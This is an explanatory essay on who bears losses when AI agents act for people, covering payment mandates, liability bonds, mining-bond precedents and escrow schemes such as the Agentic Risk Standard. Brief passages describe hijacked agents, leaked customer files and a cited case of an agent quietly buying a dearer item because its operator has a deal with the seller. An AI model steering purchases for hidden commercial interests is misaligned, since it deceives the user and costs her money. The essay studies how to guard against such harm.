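Albu reported on 19 October that regulatory officials had privately welcomed the banks' restrictions on access, though they thought the law on liability might need clarifying. The Federal Reserve declined to comment. The banks' new terms have been less welcome. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were examining the banks' liability policies, and PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported the next day that California was looking at whether the banks were unfairly shifting losses onto customers. Lawyers quoted in Law360's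 *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect the question to reach the courts.

For now, a customer who has shared her login with an AI agent and changed her mind should tell the bank in writing that the agent no longer has permission, and change the password. Under Regulation E, she is liable for transfers made by someone she gave access to until she tells the bank that person is no longer authorised.

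### What a signed mandate proves

Many of these disputes arise because the seller and the bank can't see the limits the customer set for her agent. A payment mandate is a digitally signed record of what she authorised, which they can check. Google published the best-known mandate scheme, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 companies.

In the original version, a customer who is present signs a particular purchase. The AI agent finds a pair of running shoes, and the seller signs a cart listing the shoes, the price and the delivery details. The customer sees the cart on her phone and signs it with a key stored there. If anyone later changes the price from $90 to $110, her signature no longer matches the cart. The card network and her bank also receive a record showing that an AI agent was involved and whether she was present.

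A customer who won't be present for a purchase first signs a description of what she wants, for example "running shoes, size 7, under $120, refundable, by Friday". The AI agent can then buy something that matches the description while she is asleep. A seller that isn't sure its product matches can insist that she come back and confirm.

Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, both announced in April 2025, replace the card number with a token for a particular AI agent. The customer can set conditions on the token's use and cancel it without cancelling her card. Visa later added a protocol that lets a shop check a signature to confirm that Visa trusts an AI agent. This helps the shop tell a customer's assistant from a malicious bot, but like a delegation token, it doesn't show that the customer wanted the shoes.

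Mandates would change the three cases by different amounts. If the owner signed a cart containing a toaster, she would find it very hard to deny authorising the toaster, even if she approved the cart without reading it, as people often do with an AI agent's requests. A mandate would help her most with the $150 delivery. Unlike a private instruction, a signed limit of $100 would let anyone who checks see the overspend, so the seller or the bank that let it through would have a poor claim to keep her money.

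Signed mandates only partly solve hijacking. A thief who controls a customer's AI agent can't forge a signature from her phone, so he can't get a new $6,000 payment past a bank that requires one. But he can still steer the agent to a fake shop that offers running shoes for $119. That purchase satisfies every condition she signed, so she has to rely on the ordinary card rules for goods that never arrive. This protection also doesn't cover a customer whose agent logs in to the bank's website with her password, because no mandate is involved.

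People can also dispute what a validly signed instruction means. "Comfortable shoes for a wedding" might or might not cover white trainers, and someone has to decide. Riedl and Desai mention a real shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Nobody would have wanted that in an ordinary week, but some people might during a shortage, and an instruction to buy eggs at the best price doesn't settle how much is too much. A price cap would, but the customer might forget to set one.

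Riedl and Desai's main finding concerns a loss that the customer may never notice. They argue that training models to be helpful, honest and harmless doesn't give an AI agent a duty of loyalty or make it disclose whom it represents. In one of their examples, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The agent has stayed under the limit and delivered the right item, so the mandate is valid and the payment is authorised. The user has lost $25, but she won't know to complain unless she checks the prices herself or the company has to reveal its deals with sellers.

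## Designing a bond: amount, trigger, judge and payee

Nobody can recover leaked customer records the way a bank can sometimes recover a payment. The shop's customers would have to win damages from the owner, and they could collect at most $20,000 from her. A bond is money or a guarantee that someone puts up beforehand and forfeits, wholly or partly, after a defined failure. It could give the customers more to collect and the owner more reason to prevent the leak, but it may do neither if it is too small or the wrong person controls it.

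### The judgment-proof problem

A person is judgment-proof if they have too few reachable assets to pay the damages they may owe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone who has $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of harm. They can lose only $30,000, so the other $70,000 of harm gives them no reason to be careful. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, makes the same point about a ten-year-old, who might behave no differently if a mistake would cost $10 million instead of $10,000.

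Under strict liability, the shop owner expects to lose 1% of $20,000, or $200, if she takes no precautions. Testing and narrower access would reduce that to 0.3% of $20,000, or $60. She would spend $400 to save $140, so she has no financial reason to take these precautions, even though they would spare her customers $700 of expected harm.

A negligence rule gives her a somewhat stronger reason to take the precaution, because a careful owner owes nothing. Spending $400 would save her the whole $200, which still isn't enough. She would need to have at least $40,000 to lose before the precaution paid for itself under negligence, and about $57,000 under strict liability.

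Having little to lose also leads her to delegate too many jobs. Writing birthday offers, one of the three jobs she considered delegating earlier, is worth only $500 to her. Delegating it without precautions exposes customers to $1,000 of expected harm, but she bears only $200 of that, so she goes ahead. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

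His 1986 article considers several remedies. The law can make people buy insurance, require them to own a minimum amount of assets before they start, extend liability to someone richer, regulate safety directly, or threaten prison. A bond is closest to the minimum-asset rule, but the owner has to set the money aside, so she can't spend or hide it before anyone claims.

### How large the forfeiture has to be

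Let c be the cost of care, p₀ the chance of a leak without it and p₁ the chance with it. Let q be the chance that the customers can prove the failure, and F the amount the owner forfeits if they do. Without care she expects to forfeit p₀qF. With care she spends c and expects to forfeit p₁qF. Care is the cheaper choice for her once

F ≥ c / ((p₀ − p₁) × q).

For the shop, c is $400 and the drop in risk is 0.7 percentage points. If the customers can always prove the failure, the smallest forfeiture that works is about $57,000. If they can prove it only half the time, the smallest forfeiture is about $114,000.

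Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that economists had used the same terms for injurers who can't pay and injurers whom nobody catches. The two problems need different remedies. A bond addresses the owner's lack of money, while better logs address the lack of proof. In this example, logs that made proof certain would halve the bond.

The formula doesn't include the $100,000 harm, which determines whether the precaution is worth $400 and how much the customers need in compensation. So a $57,000 bond could be large enough to make the owner careful and still leave her customers $43,000 short.

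A much-cited proposal from environmental economics, Costanza and Perrings's *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (1990), would make a firm post a bond equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage it might do. This suits activities whose odds of causing damage are unknown, where the formula above can't be used. It also gives the firm a reason to research the danger, because the firm would get some of its money back if it found good evidence that the danger was smaller. Perrings's *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research* deals with such activities, which have no track record. A new AI agent fits that description reasonably well, at least for its first few months.

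### When a bond is worth its cost

Suppose the owner locks up $115,000 in cash for the 30 days, and the money could have earned 6% a year elsewhere. She loses about $567 in earnings. The precaution gains only $300 after its $400 cost, so the bond costs more than it achieves.

A surety is a firm that guarantees a bond for a fee and can reclaim any payout from the principal. At 2% a year, a surety would charge about $189 for the month, which leaves $111 of the gain. The break-even fee is a little over 3% a year. *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty* (Costanza and Cornwell, 1992) puts the usual cost of a surety at between 1% and 5% of the bond, so the shop's fee could be more or less than the gain. If the surety charged a flat 2% however short the job, the fee would be $2,300 and the bond would not be worth buying.

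Costanza and Cornwell think that cash bonds needn't cost much either, because the money can earn interest in escrow, where a third party holds it until stated conditions are met. If it earned 4%, the owner would lose only the other 2%, or $189. But that helps little if the owner has only $20,000 and must borrow the rest, probably at well over 6%.

The surety's guarantee alone gives the owner no new reason to be careful. If the surety pays out $115,000, it can reclaim only the $20,000 she has, so she has no more to lose than before.

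The surety does have a reason to make her careful. Suppose again that customers can prove half of all leaks. If she takes the precaution, the surety's expected loss is 0.3% × 50% × $95,000, or about $142, which its $189 fee covers. If she doesn't, the expected loss is $475, more than the fee. A sensible surety would therefore inspect the AI agent's access before signing, and refuse to issue the bond if file export was on. If the surety doesn't inspect, the bond still protects customers but doesn't make a leak less likely.

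Comparing the fee with $300 leaves out the jobs that the owner shouldn't delegate at all. The table takes the earlier value of each of the three jobs and subtracts expected harm and the cost of any precautions, but not the cost of the bond.

| Job | Worth to the owner | Net benefit with $20,000 at stake | Net benefit with a large enough bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' email | $2,000 | $1,000, without precautions | $1,300, with precautions |
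| Reordering stock | $900 | −$100, without precautions | $200, with precautions |
| Writing birthday offers | $500 | −$500, without precautions | $0, because she stops |

The bond does most good on the birthday offers, where it puts her off a job that isn't worth its risk.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that customers who know a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one, which gives the seller a reason to make it safer. Requiring the seller to hold assets then tends to do more harm than good. This argument against a bond seems stronger for a seller whose customers are companies that can ask to inspect its settings than for the shop. The people at risk from the shop's AI agent are also its customers, but they can't see whether the agent can export their addresses, and most have probably never wondered.

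### Bonds for mines and buildings

Since 1977, US federal law has required coal companies to restore the land they mine and to post a bond in case they don't. The National Mining Association's *Mine Reclamation 2025* (2025) counts 3,057,893 acres on which regulators have released bonds since 1978. Some companies would no doubt have restored their land anyway, so the bonds didn't cause all of this restoration.

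A bond that is too small becomes a problem when the company fails. Canary Media's *Will the dying coal industry leave its mess for others* cites a count of more than 50 coal bankruptcies in ten years. Appalachian Voices' *Repairing the Damage* (2021) estimated that finishing mine restoration in seven eastern states would cost between $7.5 billion and $9.8 billion, against about $3.8 billion in bonds. Appalachian Voices is a campaign group, and its estimate is rough, based on average costs per acre. Bonds won't have to cover the whole cost, because solvent companies will do some of the work themselves. But a bond for one mine usually can't pay for another, so the money may not be available for the mines that need it.

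The shortfall arose partly because the amounts were too low or went out of date. Virginia lets some companies pay a fee per acre into a shared pool. That fee has not changed since 1991 and has lost about 58% of its real value, according to the Virginia Conservation Network's *Reclaiming Coal Mines*. Costanza and Cornwell mention mines whose bonds were so small that defaulting was cheaper than restoring the land.

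Some states also accepted "self-bonds", a company's own promise to pay, backed by its own finances. Such a promise is worth least when the company goes bankrupt, which is when the state needs it. *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that regulators held about $10.2 billion in bonds of all kinds in 2017. It recommended that Congress abolish self-bonds, which Congress had not done by February 2026.

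A shared pool can fail if a large enough member collapses. DeSmog's *Exposed* (2020) quotes court filings in which West Virginia's environment department warned that the collapse of a single operator could overwhelm the state's pool, then worth $61.6 million.

Mines for gold and other hard-rock minerals on federal land have a better record. Courthouse News reports that the Bureau of Land Management, which oversees many of them, stopped accepting self-bonds in 2001 after a series of bankruptcies. The bureau also reviews bond amounts every year. GAO's *Hardrock Mining* (2019) found that in October 2017 the bureau held over $3 billion, only about $11 million less than it thought it needed. That shortfall is based on the bureau's own cost estimates, which may be too low. The Forest Service, which held another $251 million, couldn't say whether it was enough, because the details were in more than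 500 paper files in 14 states.

Boyd (2001), in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*, concluded that such rules needed improvement but significantly helped with deterrence, enforcement and recovering costs. That still seems fair. The coal shortfalls are a reason to update the amounts and refuse self-bonds, but not to abandon bonds, since the land would hardly be in better condition without them.

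Bonds are easier to design for construction than for AI agents. Since 1935, the Miller Act has required contractors on American federal projects to post bonds guaranteeing that they will do the work. Anyone can see whether a building is finished, the contract states its price, and the government is the obvious payee. A data leak, by contrast, may stay hidden for months, and its cost depends on what a thief does with the data.

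There is less evidence that bonds change how people behave. Cornwell and Costanza (1994), in *An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system*, had 36 people play 101 rounds of a computer game in which they ran a polluting company for 60 simulated years. Players chose how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing waste. At first they paid for damage afterwards, in uncertain amounts. Between years 20 and 40, the game switched to a bond paid in advance, with refunds for doing less damage. The companies produced more than four times as much waste per unit of profit under the old system as under the bond, after adjusting for the game's bias towards the bond.

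This is weak support because the bond always came second, when players had had more practice, and the game paused to announce it, which gave them a chance to rethink. The degree of uncertainty about the later penalties also made little difference, although removing that uncertainty is supposed to be the bond's advantage. Cornwell and Costanza call their results preliminary.

Coal also shows what happens when many companies fail together. AI agents could also fail together, because thousands of shops may run the same model. A surety that guaranteed 10,000 shops for $189 a month each would collect $1.89 million a month. If one faulty update caused provable leaks at 5% of them, the surety would lose $47.5 million, or about 25 months of fees, even after taking each owner's $20,000.

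### Who posts the bond, and for how long

The AI agent's provider may be better placed than the shop owner to post the bond, even though the owner chooses what the agent can reach. A surety can't inspect 10,000 small shops for $189 each, but it could inspect one provider, which can see every shop's settings and switch off file export for all of them. Providers also usually meet the general condition in Shavell's 1986 article for moving liability to someone else, which is having assets to lose and some control over the person causing the risk.

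If only the provider has money at stake, the owner can be careless at its expense. To discourage this, the provider could post the bond and recover a fixed sum from any owner who breaks her stated limits. A provider might also place the bond in a subsidiary with no other assets. Congress.wiki's *Bond Improvement and Reclamation Assurance Act of 2026* (2026) summarises an American bill that would close a similar loophole in coal mining by making anyone who owns 30% or more of a company share its restoration costs.

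Small businesses could also form associations that post bonds for their members, as Costanza and Cornwell suggest. Members would then have good reason to check on one another, but West Virginia's experience suggests limiting how much of the pool can depend on any one member.

Pearson considers making the AI agent post its own capital when nobody can trace its owner. The threat of losing that capital works only if the agent persists as the same entity, cares about money and holds it where a court can reach it. If registration requires capital, an agent that nobody funds must first earn the money outside the system it is trying to join. It could also pay a person to open an account for it and act through that person instead.

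How long a bond should last depends on how long the precaution lasts. Suppose the shop runs its AI agent for a year, and the $400 buys access limits that last all year. Over twelve 30-day periods, the chance of at least one leak is about 11.4% without the limits and 3.5% with them. With $20,000 of her own money at stake, the limits reduce the owner's expected loss by about $1,560 if proof is certain, or $780 if it succeeds half the time. Both exceed $400, so she would set the limits even without a bond, though a yearly bond would still help compensate customers. Bonds for single jobs make more sense when she has to pay for the precaution each time, as with testing a new set of instructions.

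Late claims are harder to deal with, because a customer may discover six months later that someone has used her card details. If the surety had to guarantee the full bond for another 180 days, its fee would rise from $189 to about $1,323, far more than the extra protection is worth. The parties could instead reduce the bond in steps as late claims become less likely.

Pennsylvania has a long-term version of this problem with polluted mine water, which can need treatment for decades, and it uses trust funds to pay for it. According to Pennsylvania DEP's *Bureau of Mining Programs Oct 23, 2025 Update* (2025), 71 of these funds were fully funded, with $323.2 million against a target of $271.9 million. Another seven held $49.3 million of the $129 million they needed.

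### What triggers forfeiture

The amount needed changes a good deal with the event that costs the owner her bond.

| Trigger | Amount needed if proof is certain | If proof succeeds half the time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any leak | $57,000 | $114,000 | Careful owners sometimes lose the bond |
| A leak after the owner skipped the precaution | $40,000 | $80,000 | Someone has to decide what care was reasonable |
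| Breaking the stated limits, found by checking one shop in ten | $4,000 | $8,000 | Too small to compensate customers |
| Recklessness | No amount makes her spend the $400 | No amount | Depends on what she knew |

Checking whether an owner has kept to the limits allows a much smaller bond, because an inspector can find a failure even if no leak follows. An owner who leaves file export on has a 10% chance of an inspection but only a 1% chance of a leak. For this to work, her authority record has to say that export will be off, and somebody has to check that it is. Software could check account permissions very cheaply.

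Forfeiting the bond for any leak is simple, and it rewards the owner for precautions that an inspector would miss. But it will seem unjust to an owner who did everything right, and if a provider's filter failed, the customers may collect from the wrong person.

Recklessness works badly as the only trigger because it requires awareness of the risk. An owner who never thought about leaks would keep her bond, so the bond would give her no reason to start. The reckless owner in the earlier example could have prevented $14,000 of expected harm in five minutes. Even with only $20,000 to lose, she would have saved herself $2,800 in expected losses. Someone who passes up that saving probably isn't weighing the figures, and a larger bond may not change her mind. A finding of recklessness seems more useful for deciding whether anyone should guarantee her again.

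A mixture is probably the most sensible arrangement for the shop. She could forfeit a few thousand dollars for breaking her limits, whether or not harm follows, and a separate guarantee could compensate customers for a leak.

The Delegation Risk Framework's *Incentive Patterns*, an undated set of design sketches for AI agents, grades forfeiture by type of failure, from 10% of the bond for a minor error to 50% for misusing data and 100% for deception or harmful output. Grading is sensible, since an owner who has already lost the whole bond over a small mistake has no reason to avoid a big one. The percentages are harder to defend because they ignore how many people are harmed. A shop with a $115,000 bond would forfeit $57,500 whether it misused ten customers' records or ten thousand.

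### Who decides, and on what evidence

The judge shouldn't gain or lose from the decision. The provider would like to blame the owner, the surety would like to avoid paying, and customers want the money. Even a public regulator may have a reason to be lenient. Savage (2022) told a congressional committee that coal regulators were reluctant to use all their powers because doing so might push companies into insolvency. The cost of restoration grows while such a regulator waits.

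Costanza and Cornwell propose a body somewhat like a court, with access to independent scientists. The company would have to prove that it deserved its money back, which shifts the cost of uncertainty from the public to whoever profits from the activity. This works for a mine, where an inspector can walk over the restored land. The same rule would be unfair to the shop owner, because she can't prove that nobody copied her customer file.

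The shop's owner can prove what access she gave and which limits she set, so the burden of proof could be split. The customers would have to show that their data probably came from the shop. The owner would then have to produce her authority record and a complete log, and gaps in the log would count against her. An arbitrator could decide from those documents, for the same fee whoever wins.

Mistakes by the arbitrator change how large the bond has to be. The $80,000 bond, which the owner loses only if she skipped the precaution, assumes that the arbitrator catches half of the careless owners who have leaks and clears all the careful ones. If he wrongly condemns one in ten careful owners who have leaks, the bond has to rise to about $85,000 to have the same effect. If he condemns half of them, it has to rise to $114,000, and investigating fault serves no purpose because he condemns careful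 and careless owners at the same rate. Hindsight makes judges prone to condemning careful owners.

An owner should be able to appeal before the money is paid out. Delegation Risk Framework sketches an appeal process that pauses any further forfeiture while an independent arbitrator reviews both sides' evidence and gives reasons for the decision. Customers might wait months if every owner appealed. It would be fairer to pay the undisputed part of their losses at once and keep the rest in escrow, with a deadline for deciding the appeal.

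### Who gets the money

The owner loses the same amount whether a forfeited bond goes to her customers, to the state or to nobody. Some proposed payment systems for AI agents would destroy the bond. Nobody would then profit from inventing a failure, but the customers would get nothing.

Moonbeam's *The bond should pay the victim* (2026) argues for paying the injured party, up to the damage the judge finds. Moonbeam has a commercial interest because it is building a system of this kind, but the case for compensation is strong. The paper also claims that this cap keeps a bond from becoming "a lottery ticket", because nobody profits from having been wronged.

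The cap can also weaken the deterrent. If the shop's customers can prove the failure only half the time, the precaution reduces what the owner expects to forfeit on $100,000 of damage by 0.7% × 50% × $100,000, or $350. The precaution costs $400, so she skips it. Under the cap, she has enough reason to take it only if proof succeeds at least 57% of the time. Below that rate, deterring her requires a forfeit larger than the damage. The customers could still receive only their losses, and the surplus could go to a fund for victims who can't identify who harmed them.

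Paying the surplus to the body that judges the cases would be a mistake, because an agency funded by forfeited bonds would have a reason to find too many failures. Coal regulators have had the opposite incentive.

Paying victims also invites false claims. Suppose that in one month out of 500, a customer wins the whole bond for a leak that never happened. That adds an average of $230 a month to the cost of a $115,000 bond, which is more than the surety's fee. Careful and careless owners face these claims equally, so the claims add nothing to deterrence. Together with the fee, they cost more than the $300 that the precaution gains.

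The owner could join in the fraud. Suppose her friend falsely claims a $100,000 loss, she admits everything, and the surety pays. The surety takes her $20,000, and she and her friend share a profit of $80,000. To prevent this, the judge should ask for proof of each loss even when the owner confesses. He should also wait until other customers have had time to claim, then divide the money in proportion to their losses. Otherwise a friend who files first could take the whole bond before the real victims hear about it.

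### Whether the bond is the limit

A bond could cap the owner's loss, or it could be a first payment, after which customers can sue her for the rest. If they can sue, the bond can be smaller because her own $20,000 is also at risk. A bond of about $37,000 then brings the total to the $57,000 she needs to have at stake when proof is certain.

The best-known precedent for limiting liability to the fund is the Roman *peculium*, the fund a slave traded with. If the slave failed to pay a supplier, the supplier could sue the owner, generally for no more than the value of the fund plus any benefit the owner had received from the deal. The owner could invest in a business without risking his house, and the supplier knew there was something to claim against.

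The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, among others, has suggested a digital *peculium* for robots and other artificial agents. In the shop example, a register would show that the AI agent had, say, $5,000 available to cover claims. A supplier could check the balance before accepting an order, and if the agent ordered something absurd, the supplier could claim the $5,000 but not the owner's savings.

Roman owners had less protection than this suggests. An owner who had ordered the particular deal, or put the slave in charge of a shop, could owe the full amount. A principal who tells an AI agent to run her stock orders looks much more like that owner. Roman owners could deduct what the slave owed them from the slave's fund before other creditors collected. A digital version would need to stop the principal from emptying the fund in the same way when she learns of a coming claim.

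The limit also applied to contracts, where the supplier had chosen to deal with the slave. If the slave stole or damaged something, the owner had to pay the victim for the wrong or hand over the slave. Handing over an AI agent would compensate nobody, because the owner can start another copy. By contrast, the seized ship in Leibo and colleagues' maritime example has a resale value, and a court can sell its cargo too.

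So a digital *peculium* seems reasonable for suppliers who can check the balance and refuse the order. It is a poor rule for the shop's customers, who never agreed to limit their recovery to $5,000, so for them the bond should be a minimum.

### Users it excludes and harms it can't cover

An owner with $20,000 may not find anyone willing to guarantee $115,000. Costanza and Cornwell accept this result because they think businesses that can't cover the cost of the harm they might do shouldn't pass that cost to the public. They expect small firms to respond by finding safer ways to work.

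Shavell's 2005 article shows that this answer overlooks some people with few assets who would gain more from an activity than others would lose, even if they were careless. For the shop's owner, answering email is worth $2,000 and causes $1,000 of expected harm without precautions, a net benefit of $1,000. A bond that makes her careful adds $300 to that benefit, but if she can't get one and has to stop, the whole $1,000 is lost. For this reason Shavell finds that the best minimum-asset requirement is always below the full harm. People who fall just short of the full amount already have nearly the right incentives, so excluding them prevents little harm and stops some useful work.

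If the required bond is too large, people may also move to providers that ignore the requirement. A shop owner could move her AI agent to a personal account in an afternoon. Pearson compares an excessive bond to making banks hold capital worth 80% of their business, which would send much of their lending to less regulated firms.

The better way to help small users is to reduce the bond they need. If an owner removes the AI agent's access to card details and addresses, the agent can leak less, so even a bond based on the worst case can be much smaller. A provider could offer this restriction as a standard setting, with one guarantee covering all the shops that use it.

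Some harms are too large for a bond to work. Suppose an AI agent with access to a hospital's network has a one-in-a-million chance each month of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1,000 a month, the same as for the shop's leak without precautions. If a $400 precaution would remove the danger, the formula gives a forfeiture of $400 million, even with certain proof. Hardly any principal could post that much, and a smaller bond wouldn't make the precaution worth its cost to the principal.

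For such cases the law has to require the precaution directly, or forbid the access until the provider has shown that its AI agent can't do that much damage. Shavell warns that safety rules are only as good as the regulator's knowledge, and that people who comply still don't pay for the risk that remains. A regulator may know little about how a new AI agent will fail, but it can check whether the agent has a login to the hospital's network.

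## Escrow, collateral and staking systems for AI agents

A bond for the shop needs someone to hold the money, someone to decide whether the AI agent failed, and rules for both about who receives what. Since 2025 several groups have written such rules, and software now carries out some of them. Most of these systems protect a customer who hires an AI agent for a job. The people at risk from the shop's AI agent never hired it, so the systems would need changes to protect those people.

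### The Agentic Risk Standard

Hua, Peng and colleagues set out one of the most complete designs, the Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), in *Quantifying Trust* (April 2026). They come from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two companies that develop tools for AI-agent commerce, t54.ai and Virtuals. ARS specifies who may move money at each stage of a job but leaves the pricing of risk to others.

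A customer requests a job, directly or through an AI assistant, and a provider's AI agent does the work. An underwriter, who acts much like an insurer, can promise to repay the customer if the job fails. An evaluator checks the result and rules on disputes.

The customer and the provider first negotiate and sign an agreement that states the task, the fee, the deadlines and how the evaluator will judge success. Every later message has to include a hash of the agreement, so neither side can switch to a different version.

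ARS handles the provider's fee separately from any customer money the AI agent needs for the job. The customer puts the fee in escrow before work starts, and it goes to the provider or back to the customer depending on the evaluator's verdict. Fee escrow is enough for a slide deck or a report, where the customer risks little beyond the fee.

If the AI agent has to trade the customer's money, it gets that money before anyone can check its work. For these jobs, ARS offers optional cover from the underwriter, who assesses the job and quotes a premium and an amount of collateral. The cover begins only if the customer pays the premium and the provider locks up the collateral.

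Either the customer or the underwriter must then approve the release of the customer's funds. If an AI assistant acts for the customer, the assistant must also sign. The funds can therefore be released without the customer approving that step, although he must have approved the premium.

### Exchanging $10

In an example from Hua and colleagues, a customer named Andy has his assistant ask a provider to change $10 into Canadian dollars. Andy offers a fee of $0.50, but the provider asks for $2, and they sign at that price. The underwriter requires a $0.20 premium from Andy and $1 of collateral from the provider. Andy's total of $2.20 is unrealistically high for changing $10, but the small numbers make the payments easy to follow.

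If all goes well, the AI agent changes the money through a bank and submits the receipt, which the evaluator compares with the agreement. The provider receives its $2 fee and gets its $1 back. The underwriter keeps the $0.20.

Suppose instead that the AI agent sends the $10 to a stranger's account, and that the cover includes unauthorised transfers up to that amount. Andy gets his $2 fee back and claims the $10. The provider forfeits its $1 towards the claim and the underwriter pays the other $9. Andy loses only his premium, and the underwriter loses $8.80 net of that premium. At this price, the underwriter breaks even only if about one job in 45 fails this way.

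The $1 of collateral wouldn't stop a dishonest provider. A provider that kept Andy's $10 would lose the collateral and miss out on the fee, but still end up $7 better off than if it had done the job. Stealing would leave it worse off only if it had more than $8 locked up. Andy's protection in this example comes almost entirely from the underwriter, who therefore needs to know which providers to trust.

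The job may also end up without cover, because the underwriter refuses it, Andy thinks the premium is too high, or the provider doesn't want to lock up collateral. The job then stops unless Andy personally signs to accept the whole risk, which his assistant can't do for him. If he signs and the $10 disappears, he can still recover his fee, but ARS gives him no claim to the $10, so he would have to pursue the provider for it under ordinary law.

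In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Chandler Fang, the founder of t54, complained that the financial system can only "defer all liability back to a human". ARS also returns all liability to a human whenever its cover fails. Andy must at least be told, though he may sign as automatically as many people approve an AI agent's commands.

### What the simulation found

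Hua and colleagues tested the design on 5,000 simulated jobs. Half of the jobs involved less than about $55, a few involved far more, and the average chance of failure was 15%. If a job failed, the customer lost all the money involved. Customers estimated the risk from 100 past jobs, with some error, and bought cover if they expected to lose more than the premium.

The underwriter demanded more collateral for riskier jobs. Providers agreed to post it about 90% of the time when the amount was tiny and 10% of the time when it equalled the customer's whole stake. When a provider refused, half of the customers went ahead without cover and half cancelled.

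| What the researchers varied | Fall in customers' losses | Fall in failures | Underwriter's final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markup on the premium, from 0 to 100% | From 61% with no markup to 24% with the highest | 12–23% | −$1,412 with no markup; positive from 10% upwards, with a peak of $9,431 |
| Underwriter's errors in judging risk, with no markup | Up to 91% | About 19% with no errors; 40–42% when it overestimated risk | As low as −$67,483 |
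| How steeply collateral rose with risk, and from what level | 16–44% | 7–31% | $1,405 to $11,166 |

The fall in customers' losses overstates their gain because it leaves out the premiums they paid. An underwriter that judges risk perfectly and adds no markup collects, on average, what it pays out. As a group, its customers therefore gain only from the collateral that providers forfeit and from the failures that are avoided. Each customer also swaps a possible large loss for a small certain one, which may well be worthwhile.

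Hua and colleagues take the $1,412 deficit as proof that an underwriter needs a markup. Under their own formulas, the underwriter should have broken even on average, so the deficit was probably bad luck. An underwriter with no reserves still needs a markup, though, because ordinary bad luck can ruin it.

Underestimating risk did far more damage. In the extreme case, the underwriter missed every risk, so the formula set the premium at zero. The share of customers taking cover rose from 45% to 82%, and the underwriter ended up $67,483 in debt. The 91% fall in losses comes from this part of the experiment, where cover was free or nearly free. A real underwriter would have run out of money and stopped paying claims. Overestimating risk was safer for the underwriter, but it led to collateral demands that even good providers would often refuse.

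The simulation doesn't test whether collateral makes providers more careful, because each simulated provider had a fixed chance of failure regardless of how much it stood to lose. Collateral prevented failures only by stopping jobs from going ahead, and the results don't include the value of the good jobs it also stopped. The jobs failed independently, so the simulation leaves out the risk of many AI agents failing together.

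Hua and colleagues invented the failure rates in their simulation rather than trying to match real ones. The simulation is useful for checking that the rules fit together and for seeing what an underwriter gives up when it changes its terms. It can't remove what they regard as the main obstacle to using ARS, which is the difficulty of estimating risk.

### Protecting people who never signed

The shop owner is in Andy's position. ARS could repay her if a provider's AI agent lost her money, but her customers would have no claim if the agent leaked their records, because they aren't parties to the agreement. ARS would have to change in several ways to protect them.

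| | ARS | A bond that protects strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Who puts up the money | The provider and the underwriter | The principal, or a surety on her behalf |
| Who can claim | The customer who signed | Anyone the AI agent harms |
| What counts as failure | Breaking the signed agreement | Causing harm or exceeding the stated limits, even if the job succeeds |
| When the money goes back | After the evaluator passes the job | After strangers have had time to discover a loss |
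| Who appoints the evaluator | The customer and the provider | Somebody independent of both |
| If nobody will provide cover | The customer can accept the whole risk | The job stops, or the principal reduces the AI agent's access |

The last change matters most because Andy can choose to risk his own $10, but the shop owner can't accept a risk on behalf of her customers.

The test of failure also has to change. An AI agent could reorder the right stock but also send the customer file to a thief, and it would still pass under ARS because it did what the agreement asked. Andy can lose no more than the money he hands over, but a $300 order can lead to a $100,000 leak, so a quote based on the order's size would be far too low. Hua and colleagues accept that privacy harm and defamation don't yet have an agreed price.

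*ERC-8210*, a draft standard for Ethereum, comes a little closer. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record maintained by many computers so that no single company controls it. Under the draft, a provider locks up its own money as a guarantee for a particular job and names a beneficiary who can claim it. The draft gives the example of a $10,000 data analysis that never arrives. Escrow returns the price, but it doesn't cover what the buyer lost by not having the results. The beneficiary can be someone other than the buyer, but the provider has to name them in advance, and each commitment allows only one claim. If a leak harmed hundreds of people who weren't known in advance, they would need a trustee who could claim the whole sum and divide it among them.

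### Faults that a program can check

Many of these systems use smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out when coded conditions are met. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) takes the optimistic view that such a contract can serve as agreement, escrow and court, all three at once. In Xu's example, one AI agent hires another to run a computation. The second agent submits a cryptographic proof that it ran the computation, and the contract checks the proof and pays.

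Staking adds a penalty, which blockchain developers call slashing. Operators of the computers that maintain Ethereum's record lock up money, called a stake, and lose part of it if their computers sign two conflicting versions of the record. This works well because the two signatures prove the fault, regardless of what the operator knew or intended.

The same idea can cover much longer computations. A developer in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread describes AgentChain, where a worker locks collateral before submitting a result and anyone can challenge it. If the two sides disagree about a computation of four billion steps, they compare their records at several points, find the stretch where the records first differ, and repeat the process within it. After 11 rounds they reach a single step that can be checked directly. The loser forfeits its money to the winner.

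This relies on the computation having one right answer. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, point out that a simple rule-following program can be formally verified, but that current proof systems can't do the same for a language model with 13 billion parameters. Better proofs could establish that a particular model wrote an email, but not whether it should have sent it.

A program can check some of the shop's limits, such as whether an order exceeded $300, went to an unlisted supplier or came after the authority had expired. It can't reliably check whether an attachment contained something private, or whether white trainers are suitable for a wedding. If the owner's bond paid out only for faults that a program can check, it would cover an overspent budget but not most leaks.

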